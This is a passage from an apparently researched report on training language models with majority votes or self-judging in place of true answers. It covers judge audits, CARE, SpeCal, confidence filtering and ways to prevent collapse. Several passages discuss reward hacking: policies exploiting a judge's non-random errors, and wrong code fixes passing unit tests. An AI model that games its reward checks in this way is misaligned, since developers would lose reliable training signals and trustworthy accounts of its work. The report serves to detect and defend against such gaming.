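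The developer divides the questions by type and difficulty, then runs the hidden-anchor audit on each group separately. An average over all groups can mislead because a judge's mistakes cluster in some of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of its problems but 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

For each group, the audit gives the policy's accuracy p and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates (TPR and FPR). Together they determine how many of the accepted answers are right:

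share right = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers, whatever their difficulty. In a group where the policy is right 85% of the time and the judge accepts half of the wrong answers, about 92% of accepted answers are right. In a harder group, where the policy is right 30% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers, only about 40% are. Most of the drop occurs because the policy writes more wrong answers in the harder group, rather than because the judge is more lenient. If the judge accepted only half of the wrong answers there too, the share would still be only 45%.

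With that judge, a developer might sort an invented set of questions like this:

| Group | Policy's accuracy | False-positive rate | Accepted answers that are right | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step percentages | 97% | 0.5 | 98% | Mostly leave out, since little remains to learn |
| Two-step word problems | 85% | 0.5 | 92% | Self-judging |
| Programs with unit tests | 30% | 0.6 | 40% | Run the tests |
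| Competition problems without solutions | 30% | 0.6 | 40% | Pay for labels |
| Research-level proofs | 2% | 0.6 | 3% | Leave out |

Where an automatic check exists, it usually works better than a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

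But programs that check answers make mistakes too. On general science questions, rule-based checkers accepted only 35–58% of correct answers, mostly because they failed to recognise right answers written in an unexpected form. Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. An automated attacker found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixing real software bugs. Developers should therefore audit the programs as well as the judge.

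### What caution costs

A policy learns by comparing answers that received different rewards, so questions it nearly always gets right teach it little. If the policy is right with probability p, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.05 at p = 0.95. With eight rollouts per question and p = 0.95, all eight are right 66% of the time, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. At p = 0.5, all eight get the same result less than 1% of the time. A lenient judge makes easy questions even less informative, because it also approves many of the rare wrong answers.

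The useful questions therefore lie between those the policy has mastered and those the judge can't assess. If a developer wants at least a share q of accepted answers to be right, the policy's accuracy must be at least

q × FPR / [q × FPR + (1 − q) × TPR]

Suppose 90% of the answers a judge accepts must be correct (q = 0.9), and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers. If it also accepts half of wrong answers, it is usable only on questions the policy gets right at least 83% of the time. If it accepts only 5% of wrong answers, that threshold falls to 32%. Much of the value of a stricter judge is that it allows training on harder questions, from which the policy can also learn more.

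A developer could reasonably set the floor below 90%. On the hard group above, the judge still accepts correct answers 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so a policy could learn from it if the judge's errors were random. The floor protects against non-random errors, which the policy can learn to exploit. This risk is greater when the policy is usually wrong, because it produces many wrong answers that the judge might accept.

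Training only on easy problems sacrificed little accuracy in one experiment by Shafayat and colleagues. They kept the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and trained on majority votes. They chose the problems either by how often the starting model got them right, which requires true answers, or by the size of its majority, which doesn't. Neither version showed reward hacking during three passes through the data, and both reached about the same accuracy as training on true answers to the whole of DAPO. Training collapsed on both smaller and larger random subsets of DAPO in experiments by He and colleagues, so the size of the easy subset probably doesn't explain the stability. DAPO is hard enough that even its easiest third left this model plenty to learn, but the easiest third of a simpler dataset might teach it almost nothing.

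### Paying for labels where the vote is wrong

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied how to use a limited budget for true answers. They first tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse seen under majority voting. They trained Qwen3 models separately on true answers, on majority votes, and on majority votes with every wrong one masked, so that those questions had no effect on the update. Training on unmasked votes improved performance at first, but performance later fell sharply, and the accuracy of the votes was already falling before that. With the wrong votes masked, performance stayed stable.

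Masking requires the true answers, so it can only diagnose the problem. It also removes many of the hardest questions, which may partly explain the stability. But it is more direct evidence than the earlier comparisons of settings, because the rewards for the remaining questions still came from the model's own votes.

Some wrong votes do more harm than others. GRPO calculates a weight for each rollout, called its advantage, from the rollouts' rewards. Wang and colleagues measure the harm by the corrective advantage gap, which is the distance between the advantages that the vote produces and those that the true answer would produce.

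Suppose four of eight rollouts on the shop question say that the price is unchanged. If three of the others correctly say that it is 4% lower, the gap is 5.3. If only one does, it is 4.7, and if none does, it is 2.8. In the simplest case, where the rollouts' gradients are equally large and unrelated, the cosine between the two updates is

1 − gap² / (2 × number of rollouts)

With three correct rollouts this is −0.77, so training on the vote pushes the policy almost directly away from the right answer. A true label is most useful here, where the right answer nearly won. With no correct rollouts, the true label gives every rollout the same reward and produces no update. It only prevents the harm of training on the vote, and leaving the question out would do the same without a label.

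A developer can't calculate the gap before buying the label, so the team's method, CARE, predicts it. Two small networks take as input the policy's internal activations, the lengths of the rollouts and how the votes split. The first estimates how likely each question's vote is to be right. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimates, usually the top quarter, and reduces each one's weight in proportion to the estimated chance that it is wrong. The second network estimates the gap for the remaining questions. CARE buys labels for those with the largest estimated gaps, up to 20% of all questions, and drops the rest. In a batch of 64 questions, it would keep 16 votes, buy about 13 labels and drop about 35 questions.

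The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training on DAPO.

| Model | Before training | Votes only | Votes, with 20% of labels bought at random | CARE | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Random labelling did no better than using no labels, and those runs still collapsed. CARE closed 88% of the gap between training on votes and training on true answers for the 8B model, and 55% for the 4B model. On logic puzzles, the 1.7B model scored 3.6% when trained with votes, 21.0% with CARE and 20.9% with true answers.

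Dropping questions seems to matter at least as much as choosing which labels to buy. The researchers tried an "oracle" that used the true gaps to pick the best 20% of questions to label but kept the votes on all the others. It scored 39.5% with the 8B model, below CARE. Several selection methods, including random choice, did better when the researchers trained only on the bought labels. A developer without a sophisticated selector could start by doing the same.

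The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics and logic, where a label is a short answer. Labels for essays or research advice would cost more and be less certain. The researchers also had to choose by hand what share of votes to keep, and the smallest model needed a lower share (10%) because its reliability estimates were worse.

### Weighting answers by estimated reliability

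*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to questions and rollouts whose internal activations suggest that the reward is reliable. The method does not change the reward itself or require collecting labels.

SpeCal turns each of eight rollouts into a vector by averaging the model's activations over the whole answer. It then measures how far the eight vectors spread out, and over how many directions. If a fraction p_k of the variation lies along direction k, the effective number of directions is

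exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Eight rollouts can vary around their average in at most seven directions. The method gives more weight to groups that use about 45% of these directions. The rationale is that rollouts varying in only one direction offer little contrast, while rollouts scattered in every direction share no common structure. Before adjusting for how much the rollouts vary, a group whose variation is split equally among three directions gets a weight of about 1.0, a group that varies in only one gets 0.47, and a group that varies equally in all seven gets 0.09.

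SpeCal compares each rollout with the other seven in its group. It gives more weight to a rollout that differs from their average along directions in which they also vary, and less to one that differs in ways the others don't.

On six mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 42.7% after training on majority votes, 45.6% with SpeCal and 46.7% with true answers. For a Llama model already trained on reasoning examples, the figures were 47.9%, 50.3% and 51.1%. Removing any one of SpeCal's three measurements (spread, number of directions and support from other rollouts) lowered the Qwen result to between 44.2% and 44.5%. SpeCal also helped when Tang and colleagues replaced the votes with confidence rewards, and some gains were large. With token-level entropy, the average on three tests outside mathematics rose from 36.7% to 56.0%.

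These are good results for a method that uses no true answers. However, SpeCal measures a certain structure in the rollouts, which is only indirectly related to whether they are correct. If most rollouts make the same mistake by similar reasoning, they can support one another just as correct ones do. CARE is partly protected against this because it keeps comparing its estimates with bought labels. SpeCal also needs access to the model's activations, and the team tested it only on 8B models.

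### Filtering by the model's own confidence

A simpler approach is to train only on answers the model is confident about. Sumit and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Fu and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, filtering synthetic data by a model's internal confidence prevents model collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also successfully filtered by confidence when they selected by vote share.

In their trivia experiment, Sumit and colleagues found that filtering training data by confidence made a model overconfident. In each of five rounds, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the half of its answers that it was most confident about. The model started out calibrated and ended 4.6 points overconfident, while a model trained on a random half for the same number of steps ended 0.3 points underconfident. The entropy of the filtered model's answers also fell faster. Both models had almost the same accuracy,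 about 56%, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

The filter selects answers in which the model already gave most of the probability to a few words. Training on them concentrates the model's probabilities further, which affects the next round's selection. But this was a single run with one selection rule, and Sumit and colleagues present it as a warning.

The theory and the experiment are compatible, because collapse and overconfidence are different problems. The methods also differ. Fu and colleagues used a fixed base model to score several candidate answers to each question. Sumit and colleagues used the current model to score one answer per question, so the scores determined which questions to keep. Shafayat and colleagues also selected questions, but only once, using the starting model. A fixed scorer can't grow more confident during training, which may be why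 it is safer, but none of these experiments isolated that factor.

It seems safest for developers to use confidence only to help choose questions at the start, and only if an audit shows that confident answers to that group of questions are usually right. Confidence shouldn't replace the audit, because a model that is highly confident, wrongly, that the two price changes cancel would pass a confidence filter every time.

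### Self-checking on Countdown

Self-judging is most promising when a model can check an answer with a short, fixed procedure. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 29 from 3, 5 and 8 by writing 8 × 3 + 5. With four numbers, there are up to 7,680 ways to arrange the numbers, the four basic operations and the brackets, but checking one expression takes only a few steps of arithmetic.

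The researchers used 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing. The policy judged whether its own expression used each number exactly once and equalled the target. Using these judgments as the reward led to much higher accuracy than rewarding trajectory-level entropy, for both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The judgments became less accurate for a while and then recovered.

The 1.7B base model improved with only one of two versions of the judging instructions, whereas the instruction-trained model improved with both. The first version listed four conditions for the model to verify. The second, which worked for both models, also told it to reject a missing or malformed expression at once, calculate the result numerically, and not look for its own solution. The judge's reliability on the same policy and puzzles could therefore depend on a paragraph of instructions, so a developer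 should audit the exact wording used in training.

After the recovery, the judgments agreed with the truth somewhat more than half the time. That agreement rate by itself is weak evidence that the verdicts were useful, because a judge that accepted every answer would agree 60% of the time if the policy solved 60% of the puzzles. The rising success rate is better evidence. A program can check Countdown answers perfectly, so the experiment tests self-judging but gives no reason to prefer it for Countdown. It gives some support for self-judging on similar tasks, such as checking a proposed solution by substituting it into an equation, but not for judging long arguments.

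### Early stopping and drift penalties

If self-training improves a model before ruining it, a developer can try to stop training at the peak. Shafayat and colleagues did this by holding out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with true answers. Accuracy on this set peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the separate competition tests, so the small set was enough to choose a nearly optimal checkpoint.

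Stopping early preserves a gain but can't extend it. On DAPO, self-training peaked at about 75% of the final performance of training on true answers. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy never rose, so there was no gain to preserve. An average can also keep rising after the policy has started to exploit the judge on one kind of question, which is another reason to track each kind separately.

Another way to delay the fall is to fix the pseudo-labels in advance. When Shafayat and colleagues used majority votes from the starting model as labels and never updated them, training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. But in a run with fixed labels by He and colleagues, accuracy still fell to zero. The two teams used different models and training settings, so fixed labels may help, but a developer can't rely on them.

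Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model did little to prevent collapse in He and colleagues' experiments, even though this divergence jumps when the policy collapses. The runs that collapsed in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments also included a small KL penalty.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, describe a likely reason. GRPO divides the reward part of the update by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but doesn't divide the penalty. If a share p of rollouts match the majority, that standard deviation is

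√(p(1 − p))

The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5 when half the rollouts match and about 0.1 when 99% do. Dividing the reward by a smaller number makes it larger, so by the time the policy has nearly collapsed, the penalty is only a fifth as strong relative to the reward. A much larger penalty could hold the policy in place, but it would also hinder useful changes, because it depends only on how far the policy has moved.

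Developers can instead add a bonus for rare answers, to keep the policy from settling on one. Hwang and Hwang calculated how large it must be. For groups of G rollouts, the bonus prevents collapse in their model if its coefficient is above

1 / log(G − 1)

The bonus needs to be about 0.37 for 16 rollouts if the developer adds it to the reward before GRPO's division, and two to three times as large if the developer adds it afterwards. In an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on majority votes for MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse. It raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts but lowered the accuracy of single answers.

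They also proved that terms that treat all answers alike can't change which answer is most likely. Such a term can keep the right answer among the rollouts but can't make it win a vote it was losing. Keeping it there still helps if the developer later buys labels, because the model learns nothing from a true label when none of its rollouts is correct.

### Measuring the range again

The sorting describes the policy and judge at one point in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a stronger one.

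A developer who tracked only the share of accepted answers that are right could miss a rise in the judge's false-positive rate. Suppose the judge still accepts 95% of right answers but now accepts 83% of wrong ones, up from 32%. If the policy's accuracy on a group rises from 60% to 85% over the same period, the share of accepted answers that are right still rises from 82% to 87%. But the judge now accepts right answers only 12 percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from 63, so its verdicts have become a poor guide to further improvement.

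The developer should repeat the audit for each group at regular checkpoints, using the current policy's answers, and again after any change to the judge or its instructions. A jump in KL divergence is a good reason for an extra audit. The developer can drop groups the policy has mastered from training and spend the budget on harder ones. A harder group should move to self-judging only if it would still qualify at the pessimistic end of the audit's margin of error. For example, if an audit of 100 wrong answers finds a false-positive rate of 0.5, the developer should assume the rate is 0.6.

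CARE does some of this during training by updating its two networks with newly bought labels after each step. However, it buys labels only for questions whose votes it already rates as unreliable. If its first network wrongly rates a certain kind of vote as reliable, CARE may never buy the label that would reveal the mistake. A developer can guard against this by spending a small part of the labeling budget on random questions from the groups whose votes seem reliable.
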